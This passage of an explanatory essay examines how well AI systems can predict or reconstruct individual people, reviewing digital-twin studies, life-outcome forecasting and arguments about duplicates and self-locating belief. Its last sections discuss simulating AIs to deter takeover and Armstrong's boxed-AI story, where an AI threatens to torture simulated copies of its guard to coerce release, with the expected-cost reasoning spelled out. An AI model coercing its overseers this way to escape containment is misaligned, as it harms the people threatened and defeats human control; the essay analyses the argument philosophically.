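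Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper distinguishes two kinds of detail that a model can drop: those that make no lasting difference to anything, and those that completely change the system's future but never affect what the forecaster is recording. In rule 146, for example, changing a few cells can set off differences that spread without limit, while the pattern of black and white blocks stays exactly the same. So a system can be chaotic in its details and still predictable in the ways that matter to the forecaster. Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe a chaotic system that settles into one of two broad patterns of behaviour. A simple model could forecast which pattern, even though nobody could forecast the system's exact path. A brain may likewise be predictable in its broad behaviour even if its neurons are not.

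But Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which simplifications work, and that an observer can only choose among those. For example, if an AI wants to predict whether a woman will give money to a cause, whether a simple model can do so depends on how her mind works. For some people, the decision may depend on details that no simple model includes.

### Chips and brains

Computer chips show how much a model can leave out in the best case. The 6502, the processor in the Apple II home computer of 1977, contains about 10²⁰ atoms. To a programmer, its internal state is 56 bits, plus the contents of the computer's separate memory. A modern laptop can track those bits and run the old programs exactly as the original did, without modelling the atoms.

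In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use software to explain what it means for a level of description to be self-contained. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers, not on what individual electrons in the transistors do. They suggest that any system with such a level is in effect running software, and ask whether the brain is such a system.

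Engineers designed the chip this way. Each circuit treats one range of voltages as 1 and another as 0, so small disturbances disappear before they can spread. Rosas and colleagues give a reason why evolution might have produced something similar in the brain. Living things survive by controlling themselves and their surroundings, which is much easier if large-scale conditions respond reliably to large-scale actions. For example, it is easy to warm a glass of water but almost impossible to control one molecule in it. Heat also constantly jostles every molecule in the brain, so if a woman's memory of her own name depended on their exact positions, she would lose it at once.

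This is good evidence that a model can ignore individual molecules, and it may be enough to make an emulation of neurons accurate. It is much weaker evidence that people can be predicted at a level as simple as the chip's 56 bits. The most familiar candidate is the level of beliefs and desires. We predict that someone who is thirsty and thinks there is milk in the fridge will open the fridge, and we make predictions like this all day without knowing anything about neurons. But this level isn't self-contained, because a fever or three glasses of wine can change what a person decides by acting on her chemistry. To account for the wine, a model has to include some of its effects on the brain, which a list of her beliefs leaves out. Rosas and colleagues treat the question as one for experiment. They found self-contained levels in mathematical models of how networks of neurons store and recall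 memories, but these are far simpler than a brain.

### What a capable agent has to know

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that an animal carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head, which lets it try out actions before taking them. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces today's interest in world models to him. Researchers now use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots could do without world models, because "the world is its own best model".

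*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that Brooks was wrong about agents that can pursue a wide range of long-term goals. The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states and can always see which state it is in. When it takes an action, the world moves to a given new state with a fixed probability *P*. Each of the agent's goals consists of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence. Its failure rate is δ, meaning its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

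The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose a robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If it is good at reaching its goals, its choice indicates which of the two is more likely to work. By setting it many such choices, an observer can estimate the probability of every change of state from the robot's behaviour alone. If the estimate is *P̂*, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

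If an agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible (δ = 0.1) on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, its behaviour can be used to estimate the probability of an event. When the true probability is one half, the estimate must be within about 0.075 of it. If the agent does as well on goals with up to 10,001 sub-goals, the maximum error shrinks to about 0.0075. Because the information is in the agent's behaviour, the agent must contain it in some form. Richens and colleagues tested this method on agents in a random world of 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

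If a very capable AI's long-term goals depend on how customers respond to prices, it must have learned roughly how often they buy at each price. In this limited sense, it must contain a model of the people around it, but it need not have learned anything about why they buy. The theorem covers changes between whatever states the world is divided into, and a state such as "the customer bought the coat" can leave out her thoughts entirely.

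The bound is also loose for rare events, such as a decision that one woman makes once in her life. Even for a more common event, one that happens one time in a thousand, the bound for the agent with 101 sub-goals allows an error of 0.0047. The agent could treat the event as impossible, or as five times as common as it is, and still meet the standard.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other. But an agent can't reach a dead person's life, and none of its goals require it to steer events in 1850. It also can't observe other people's thoughts directly, and Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about parts of the world it can't see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to such worlds, but even then the agent would need to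 know about hidden things only as far as they affected its goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can choose perfectly without any world model when it must reach its goal with its next move.

Some AI systems do well with less than a coherent model. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When researchers blocked 1 per cent of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, which suggests that it had learned a patchwork of local rules and had no consistent map. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a system that can't cope with a closed street isn't good at a wide enough range of goals. A forecaster of people could have the same weakness. It might predict for years which train a man will catch, and have no idea what he would do if he lost his job. (How well current systems do on real people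 is a matter of measurement.)

### What the simplified model no longer contains

A good simplification preserves the answer to the question it was built for, but it discards the differences between detailed states that share a record, and nobody can recover those differences from the record. On the model road, if a pair has a count of one car, that car could be in either of two places. Forty such pairs allow 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible roads, and the simple model forecasts all of them equally well because they share the same record.

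Records of people work the same way. A correct forecast that a woman will give money is one bit, and it is the same bit for everyone else who will give. Giving each of the 8 billion people alive a different number takes 33 bits, but a number that identifies her, like the one in her passport, contains no information about how she thinks.

A simple model can therefore predict a person's choice without containing enough detail to recreate him. If an AI knew that the nineteenth-century clerk was devout and careful with money, it might correctly conclude that he would have refused a bribe. But the same description would fit thousands of other clerks, so the AI could not use it to recreate him in particular. Whether a somewhat richer model would have experiences is a separate question.

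## How well do AI systems predict individual people today?

The best recent AI models of individual people match about 75 per cent of those people's answers to a general survey, or 73 per cent without training on other people's answers to the same questions. Giving everyone the most popular answer to each question would match 59 per cent, and people match about 80 per cent of their own answers when they retake the survey two weeks later. Park, Zou and colleagues report these figures in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), whose latest version mainly uses Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5. When the same people made choices for real money, the models that weren't trained on other people's answers did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone.

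How well AI systems predict people depends on what they have to predict. They may have to predict a group's average, such as the share of voters who support a tax, or how one person differs from that average, or a single choice with serious consequences in a situation new to that person. Most of the evidence concerns groups, but an AI would have to predict the individual to reward or punish someone for her choices.

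### Groups and individuals

A model can predict a group's overall results exactly without any information about the individuals in it. Suppose three models forecast how 100 people will answer a yes-or-no question, and 70 people say yes.

| How the model forecasts | "Yes" forecasts | People it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns 70 "yes" and 30 "no" answers at random | 70 | 58 on average |
| Forecasts "yes" for everyone | 100 | 70 |
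| Uses some information about each person | 60 | 80 |

The random model gets the group total exactly right, but only 70 per cent of its 70 "yes" forecasts (49) and 30 per cent of its 30 "no" forecasts (9) are correct, for a total of 58. The informed model correctly predicts the answers of 55 people who said yes and 25 who said no, for a total of 80. It underestimates support by ten points but is by far the best at predicting individual answers.

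Language models are now fairly good at predicting how groups of people answer questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a model built without interviews or records of individuals. The model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, counting a forecast of no difference as half right, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model using demographic facts. On questions held back from its training, about 4.5 per cent of its forecast answers would have had to move to another option to match the real results. Assuming that every group answered like the country as a whole would have given an error of 5.6 per cent, so the national average was already a good predictor.

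*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) shows how much success at predicting groups can differ from success at predicting individuals. Wang and colleagues studied "digital twins", which are language models given a lot of information about one real person and told to answer as that person would. The twins came from a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. The study compared people with their twins in 12 classic experiments on judgement, each with two versions of a question.

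In the experiment on framing, changing the wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out answers are) and the twins' answers by 0.94, a reasonable match for the group as a whole. Wang and colleagues then subtracted the average answer for each wording, leaving only the differences between people, and calculated the correlation between people and their twins. A correlation is 1 when two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 when neither helps to predict the other. Here it was 0.003, so a person's own twin was essentially no better at predicting their answer than a twin picked at random.

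The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in an experiment on how proportions sway people's judgement, but there the twins' average response shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

A small average error can also be misleading. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) examines models that predict people's scores on personality questionnaires from their writing. Many of the models predicted scores close to those they would predict for anyone. If most people score near the average on a trait, such predictions are rarely far off, but they fail for unusual people.

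### What "85 per cent accurate" means

Park and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a model can capture individual differences. They recruited 1,052 American adults to match the population in age, gender, race, region, education and political party. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life story and views on society, using a script from an earlier project. Participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated the same measures.

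For each participant, the researchers gave a language model some of this material, withheld the answer it had to predict, and told it to imitate the person. They also removed survey questions that overlapped heavily with the interview. The results below are for 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| Basis of the forecast | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
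| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People usually quote a figure of 85 per cent from the original version of this study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this isn't the share of answers the models got right. It is a ratio:

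normalised accuracy = (model's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with herself two weeks later)

On the latest figures, the interview models score about 87 per cent, which is their accuracy (69.4 per cent) divided by people's own consistency (79.5 per cent). The models with both interview and survey score 92 per cent. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 per cent on the same scale, so it is more informative to measure how far the models improve on that method. Before the division, people's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points above it, and the best model without extra training is 13.5 points above it, or about two-thirds of the distance.

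Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency is fair, because we shouldn't expect a model to match answers that people don't repeat. But a model can be right more often than people repeat their answers. Suppose a woman answers yes to a question 80 per cent of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80 per cent of the time. If every survey question had two options and everyone wavered equally on all of them, with 79.5 per cent consistency, a model that always predicted each person's more likely answer would be right about 88 per cent of the time.

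Models given a person's interview and survey answers learned something about that particular person. In a test on 200 participants, their answers matched the real person's 73 per cent of the time and matched those of a model given no information about that person 64 per cent of the time. Models given only demographic facts matched the real person 61 per cent of the time and the model given no information 75 per cent of the time.

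Some of this success came from looking up answers in the interviews. They contained the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a man who mentions that he is a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

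### A larger test with unfamiliar questions

Digital twins did much worse in a "mega-study" that the marketing researcher Olivier Toubia ran with colleagues at Columbia University and elsewhere. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes its 19 studies, whose designs and outcomes the researchers registered before collecting the data. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a news article or accept an algorithm making hiring decisions. The 1,784 participants came from the dataset that Wang and colleagues used, so each already had a twin based on more than 500 answers. People and twins answered the same new questions.

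Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the gap between a person's answer and her twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin chose 6, the score was 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's and twins' answers for each outcome.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
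|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answered at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing, but it answered as a language model normally would | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of personal answers made the predictions barely more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. They raised the correlation, but a correlation of about 0.2 means the twins' answers account for only around 4 per cent of the variation between people.

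A model can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their actual answers. Peng and colleagues imagine two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4. A model that knows only their backgrounds might answer 3 for both, which is off by one point each time. A model that knows more might answer 3 and 5, which is also off by one point each time but puts the two people in the right order.

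The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated. Their averages differed from people's averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error of a poll of about ten people.

Part of the difference from Park's results comes from how the two teams measured success. In their original study, Park and colleagues calculated correlations across many questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across many people for each question. A model can score well across questions without knowing anything about the individual, because some answers are nearly universal. Almost everyone would prefer a holiday to having a tooth out, for example. But Park's latest results don't depend on this, since they show the models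 agreeing more with real individuals than with a generic model. Differences in the questions asked probably explain more of the gap. The interviews in Park's study contained or hinted at the answers to about half of the survey questions, while the mega-study asked about many new and specific things, such as hiring algorithms, that the twins' material may not have covered. The newer language model may have helped too.

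### Centaur and its critics

Another approach is to train a model directly on people's choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, Nature, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts cover about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. In one typical task, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns which one pays better.

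The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it by averaging −ln *p* over all the choices, where *p* is the probability Centaur assigned to what the person did, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the option the person chose, compared with about 57 per cent for the psychologists' models. Centaur scored better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

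It also handled some new tasks. It predicted choices in a game with three slot machines, though its training included no games with exactly three. It did better than plain Llama on logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of its training.

Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. In tests by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. These objections matter most to psychologists who want to explain the mind, since a forecaster could use a model that gets the right answers in an inhuman way.

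Liu and Ding (2025) conclude in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and replaced the instructions with an order always to press the key J. If Centaur followed instructions, its predictions of people's real choices should have become useless, but it still predicted them better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the sequence of keys each person had pressed, Centaur still did better than those models on two tasks. However, it predicted better with the original instructions.

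A person's tendency to repeat her choices helps predict what she will do next, but only for a forecaster who has just watched her make many similar choices. Centaur's results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would predict a decision that someone makes once. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for digital twins, it did worse than a general-purpose language model, though they warn that the way they formatted the questions may partly explain this.

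### One choice with something at stake

Park's economic games come closest to testing whether a model can predict a choice that costs the person something. They included the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. The researchers put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each forecast was from the person's actual choice. The average error was 0.27 for models given demographic facts and 0.29 for models given the interview and survey, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample's average choice for everyone. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average.

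A two-hour interview about someone's life therefore didn't help predict what she would do with money. One reason is that the models' choices were closer to the highest-earning ones than people's choices were. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how well people keep to them when money or reputation is at stake. Their specially trained model reduced the error to 0.24, but only by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

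AI systems also have trouble predicting people in unfamiliar situations. People tend to stick with whichever option is already selected for them. Digital twins in the mega-study showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but failed to show it in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the language model's training data included descriptions of the well-known experiment. Success on famous experiments may therefore exaggerate how well a model would predict behavior in a situation nobody has written about.

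None of these experiments asked anyone to make a life-changing decision. Such decisions could be harder to predict than small ones, because people have no practice making them. But some could be easier, because a person's deepest commitments may leave her in little doubt about what to do.

### Forecasting lives

Events years ahead are much harder to predict than survey answers. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used data on American children from birth to age nine to forecast 484 facts about them and their families at fifteen. They had over 15,000 variables to choose from and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They measured success by

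*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everybody scores 0. The median score was 0.03, which means the typical error was only about 1.5 per cent smaller than if the models had predicted the average. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen models did no better than predicting the average. The median improvement over a model that used only one variable was 0.01.

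A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's main carer was still married to the other parent (0.63) and the child's height (0.62). But the child's sex and height for their age at nine alone predicted height as well as the best of the complex models. The results are provisional because Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the families, keeping the other half for a final check.

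The study grew out of the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition held in 2017 whose results appeared in 2020. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for teenagers in the same survey, including their school grades and whether their households had trouble paying for basic needs. The organisers had data on more than 4,200 families and, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), received 160 models. None predicted well, and the best were only a little more accurate than a simple formula with four variables that an expert chose.

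The disappointing results could have come from the methods, the data or the lives themselves. A standard formula separates some of these causes. Let *Y* be what happens to a person, *X* everything the researchers know about her, *f*(*X*) their forecast, and *m*(*X*) the average outcome among all people with the same *X*. Then

average of (*Y* − *f*(*X*))² = average of (*Y* − *m*(*X*))² + average of (*m*(*X*) − *f*(*X*))².

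The last term is the error from failing to learn the pattern in the data, and better methods or data from more families can reduce it. The term before it reflects differences between people who look identical in the data. No method can reduce that error without new information about those people.

Weak methods are unlikely to be the main cause of this limited accuracy. Cantrell's automated search through thousands of models reached about the same accuracy as the Challenge winners, who had used other methods. But the search covered only established techniques. Newer ones, including models trained in advance on many kinds of tables, might do better.

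One well-chosen question can improve predictions more than a large number of routine records. Cantrell and colleagues mention a 2026 comparison by Sivak and colleagues, in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a much larger set of government records. This was mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children.

The lives themselves probably limit prediction too. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the survey to find out why their lives were hard to predict. They concluded that researchers should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. For example, if a girl's father loses his job when she is twelve, a questionnaire from when she was nine may contain no sign of it. A forecaster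 who learned about the job loss might still predict quite well how she would react.

### What a much stronger system might change

Newer language models have improved more clearly at predicting groups than individuals. Wang and colleagues tested pairs of older and newer models on how American Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other's hostility. From GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, the average error in the group results fell by almost half, from 44.8 points to 23.3, but the average correlation with individuals rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. The correlation fell slightly for another pair, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. Peng and colleagues got no better results with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro than with the older GPT-4.1.

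This is weak evidence about a far more capable AI, because the models in each comparison had the same limited information about people. Current models also seem to leave useful information unused. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the same language model's exact accuracy rose from 57.3 to 62.3 per cent in one round of questions when it was given a summary designed for the task instead of a person's full survey transcript. A stronger system might produce such summaries by itself.

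It might also have far richer data, such as years of someone's messages, purchases and movements. None of these studies gave a model anything like that, so their low scores don't show that people are unpredictable to a well-informed observer. A normalised score of 85 or 92 per cent on a survey also doesn't show that an AI is close to having a complete model of a person, because the survey covers a narrow set of questions and an AI could get most of that score without knowing anything about the person.

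More intelligence won't supply facts that nobody recorded or make people more consistent. It also can't overcome the theoretical limits on prediction, such as the limit on predicting someone who lets a random device choose for her.

The missing facts matter most for people who died long ago. Park's results suggest that an AI that knew only the nineteenth-century clerk's age, trade, religion and town would predict his opinions little better than if it always gave the most common answer of his time, assuming it knew that answer. A few pages in his own words might help a good deal, as the shortened interviews did. But those interviews covered many parts of a person's life, whereas his surviving letters might be mostly about one subject, such as rent. Park and colleagues could also compare every prediction with a living person's answer, which no one could do for the clerk.

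## Would a reconstructed mind be the person it was modelled on?

Many possible people would fit the nineteenth-century clerk's surviving records, and an AI trying to reward him would first have to work out which one he was. Suppose that the records and everything the AI knows about people in general leave *N* yes-or-no facts about his mind open, with either answer equally likely for each. Then 2ᴺ different minds fit the evidence. If *N* is 10, there are 1,024 of them, and the AI could run them all and be sure that one matched the clerk. If *N* is 300, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, roughly twice Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in all the matter in the universe.

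### How many missing facts a computer could make up for

The AI wouldn't have to store all these minds at once, because it could run them one after another in the same memory. Its limit is the number of operations it can do. If it can do *B* operations in total and each candidate takes *C*, it can try them all only when 2ᴺ × *C* ≤ *B*, which means

*N* ≤ log₂(*B*/*C*).

The table shows how many missing facts different computers could make up for by running every candidate for ten minutes as a model of spiking neurons. Each run would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

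| Computer | Operations available | Most missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| The world's AI chips at the start of 2026, running for a year | 5 × 10²⁹ | 29 |
| Bostrom's planet-sized computer, running for a billion years | 3 × 10⁵⁸ | 125 |
| Everything in the visible universe, running since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | 329 |

This version of the size objection is sound. If the records are a few hundred bits short of identifying a single mind, no computer inside the universe could try every mind that fits them. A bigger machine hardly helps, because each additional missing bit doubles the number of minds to try. The 329 bits in the last row are about what a computer uses to store 41 letters of text.

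The clerk's records would fall short by far more than that. If he left 500 pages of letters, with 2,000 characters per page and about one bit per character, they would contain a million bits. Even Landauer's low estimate of what an adult remembers is a thousand times larger. The AI could fill in some of the difference from general knowledge, since the clerk spoke the same language and knew the same streets as his neighbours, but it couldn't fill in his private memories that way.

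If the laws of physics are reversible, the missing facts may still exist in traces, however widely scattered. But no AI on Earth can catch up with the light that left the clerk's window in 1850, which is now more than 170 light years away.

Even an AI with unlimited computing power couldn't pick the clerk out of the candidates, because they all fit the evidence equally well. It could only treat them all alike, and nearly all of them would be people who had never lived.

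One reply is that many of the missing facts don't matter to who someone is. The records may not show what the clerk ate on a particular Tuesday, but two candidates who differ only in that memory are hardly different people. He would probably have forgotten the meal within a month. On this view, the AI needs to recover only the *K* facts that make him who he is, and it can fill in the rest arbitrarily.

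This is surely right about breakfast, but *K* would have to be tiny for the AI to succeed. If only one in a million of Landauer's 10⁹ bits mattered, *K* would be 1,000, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹. Allowing mistakes doesn't help enough, because an AI that guessed 1,000 open facts at random would have about a 1 in 10¹⁶¹ chance of getting at least 900 right. So the reply works only if the records already determine nearly everything important about a person. They might do so for someone whose brain an AI had scanned, but not for the clerk.

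### AIs that wonder whether they are simulated

Some people have similarly suggested that humans could restrain a dangerous future AI by arranging for their descendants, or friendly civilisations elsewhere, to simulate AIs in its position and reward the ones that spare their makers. A real AI that couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations would then have a reason to behave well.

Critics reply that the simulators wouldn't know which AI to simulate. If their uncertainty about its design and history came to *N* bits, they would need about 2ᴺ runs to have a good chance of matching it, so the real AI could remain almost certain that it was real. The problem resembles guessing how the molecules are arranged in a room full of gas that was once squeezed into a corner. A believable arrangement is easy to describe, but guessing one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards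 is hopelessly difficult.

Defenders of the plan answer that the AI is just as ignorant as the simulators. It doesn't know which details real history tends to produce, so it can't use the details it sees to tell whether it is simulated. Suppose half of all civilisations lose control of their AIs, and each of the others runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that had taken over and knew only this should think it had a two-thirds chance of being simulated, even if none of the simulated AIs matched any real one.

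Critics respond that being real is a much simpler explanation of what the AI sees than being in one particular simulation among many. Nobody has settled how an agent much smaller than its universe should weigh these explanations. But the defenders' answer helps only a simulator who wants to make an AI unsure whether it is real or simulated. Rewarding the clerk requires finding a particular individual, and the answer doesn't help with that.

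### Dr. Evil's duplicate

A copy that can't tell it is a copy could matter to the original even if the two are different people. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The message says that the Force has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the base. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders and badly if he doesn't.

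Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates. But he knows that his duplicate, Dup, also remembers growing up as Dr. Evil and feels sure of being the original. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should therefore think he is equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil, and should surrender for his own sake.

Elga begins with a simpler case, in which O'Leary is locked in the boot of a car and knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, by which time he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he doesn't remember an earlier waking, but this isn't evidence that it is one o'clock, because he wouldn't remember one at two either. Dr. Evil likewise can't use his memories to work out who he is.

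To show that the odds should be exactly even, Elga describes a man named Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. They also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. Let *a* be how confident Al should be, on waking, that he is Al. The coin doesn't affect whether Al is duplicated, so his confidence in the four possibilities should be as follows.

| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
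|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 0.1*a* | 0.1(1 − *a*) |
| **Tails** | 0.9*a* | 0.9(1 − *a*) |

Now suppose the researchers let only one of them wake: Al if the coin landed heads, and the duplicate if it landed tails. Whoever wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. His confidence in heads should therefore be

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

Elga argues that this must still be 10 per cent. Somebody was going to wake in this state however the coin landed, so waking up is no evidence about the coin. The formula gives 10 per cent only if *a* is one half. If Al were 90 per cent sure that he was Al, it would give 50 per cent, and whoever woke would have to think heads and tails equally likely, even though the coin was heavily weighted towards tails.

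Critics have called this step circular. Anyone who already gives the two identities equal odds will agree that waking is no evidence about the coin. But someone who trusts his memory of being Al will take waking as good evidence of heads, since Al wakes only after heads. The coin example shows what he has to accept, but it doesn't prove him wrong.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005) that Elga treats ignorance as if it were a known risk. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel has a good reason to give each number the same probability, but Dr. Evil has no comparable reason to settle on one half. He could instead give each possibility the same range of probabilities, such as 20 to 80 per cent, which would treat them equally without claiming to know a precise figure.

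Weatherson compares Al to Jane, who knows that her neighbour Mack has rolled a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. She thinks there is a one-in-six chance that he rolled a two. Then she hears him celebrating and realises that his horse has won. She now knows that if he rolled a two, horse two won, and because she knows nothing about the horses, she no longer has a good reason to say one in six. In the same way, whoever wakes after Elga's coin toss learns that if the coin landed heads, he is Al. If he has no precise odds for being Al, he no longer has precise odds for the coin.

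If there are infinitely many duplicates, Elga's principle also implies that each must assign probability zero to every identity it could have, even though it is certain to have one of them. Weatherson doesn't consider this a decisive refutation, because some theories of probability allow it. He adds that Elga relies on the contested view that two people whose experiences feel alike have the same evidence. On a rival view, Dr. Evil and Dup have different evidence, because the real Dr. Evil can see that he is on the moon and Dup only seems to see it.

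Weatherson's main objection is persuasive against the figure of exactly one half, but it wouldn't reassure Dr. Evil much, because a range of 20 to 80 per cent still leaves him with a serious chance of being Dup.

Elga's conclusion would allow Dr. Evil to defend himself with duplicates of his own. If he had secretly made 300 of them beforehand and arranged to mistreat any that surrendered, he would have only a 1 in 302 chance of being Dup and should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil could make millions. Elga is uncomfortable with his conclusion because it means the Earth's fate might depend on "this kind of brain race".

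### The AI in the box

Armstrong's story of the boxed AI and its guard, which appeared six years later, uses the same reasoning. The AI threatens to make several million copies of the guard, each reliving her last five minutes, and to mistreat the ones who refuse to release it.

If there are *n* copies and she gives herself equal odds of being any of them or the original, her chance of being a copy is *n*/(*n* + 1). Let *H* be how bad the mistreatment would be for her, and *D* how bad she thinks it would be to release the AI. Refusing has an expected cost of *Hn*/(*n* + 1). Complying has an expected cost of *D*/(*n* + 1), because her choice releases the AI only if she is the original. Complying therefore looks better whenever

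*nH* > *D*.

A guard who cared about the copies as much as herself would reach the same condition even if she knew who she was. She could reason that she and the copies will all make the same choice, so refusing leads to a loss of *nH* and complying to a loss of *D*. The uncertainty matters because it gives even a selfish guard a reason to comply.

Every copy of the guard in Armstrong's story would remember the same conversation with the AI. One reader argued that the guard must be the original because the AI is still waiting for an answer and hasn't made any copies yet, but every copy would draw the same conclusion and be wrong. O'Leary's case shows that the copies don't have to exist at the same time as the original.

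Other readers pointed out that a copy can't open the box, but the AI makes the threat to influence the original, who can.

A better objection is that the guard can't check the AI's claim. The AI could gain just as much by pretending to make copies, which would take far less computation. Elga avoids this problem by stipulating that the Force never lies, and Armstrong asks readers to imagine an AI they know to be trustworthy. A real guard would have to rely on the word of a machine that was threatening her. She could also doubt that the AI had enough computing power to run millions of emulations.

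Several readers asked how the AI could copy her at all when it knew her only through a text terminal. A few minutes of typing would leave almost everything about her undetermined. However, this only shows that the AI couldn't make an accurate copy, and an inaccurate one might be just as convinced that it was her. (Some readers argued that an AI has no reason to threaten a guard who is certain to refuse. That argument applies equally to threats that need no copy.)

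### What the copy has to share with the original

For Elga's reasoning to apply, the copy has to match the original exactly in everything she can notice at the moment she decides, including what she sees, how she feels and what she seems to remember. It doesn't have to match her in ways she can't notice, such as the exact arrangement of her neurons, or have a life like hers before or after that moment. Making such a copy is therefore less demanding than recreating a whole person.

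Weatherson imagines a thousand copies of a student, each in a room of a slightly different colour. The colours run from green to red and back, and no one could tell neighbouring rooms apart. If a student had to treat any two neighbouring rooms as equally likely to be hers, she would have to treat all the rooms that way, and so take seriously the possibility that her room was red even while looking at a green wall. Weatherson suggests that Elga could avoid this by counting two situations as alike only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same other situations.

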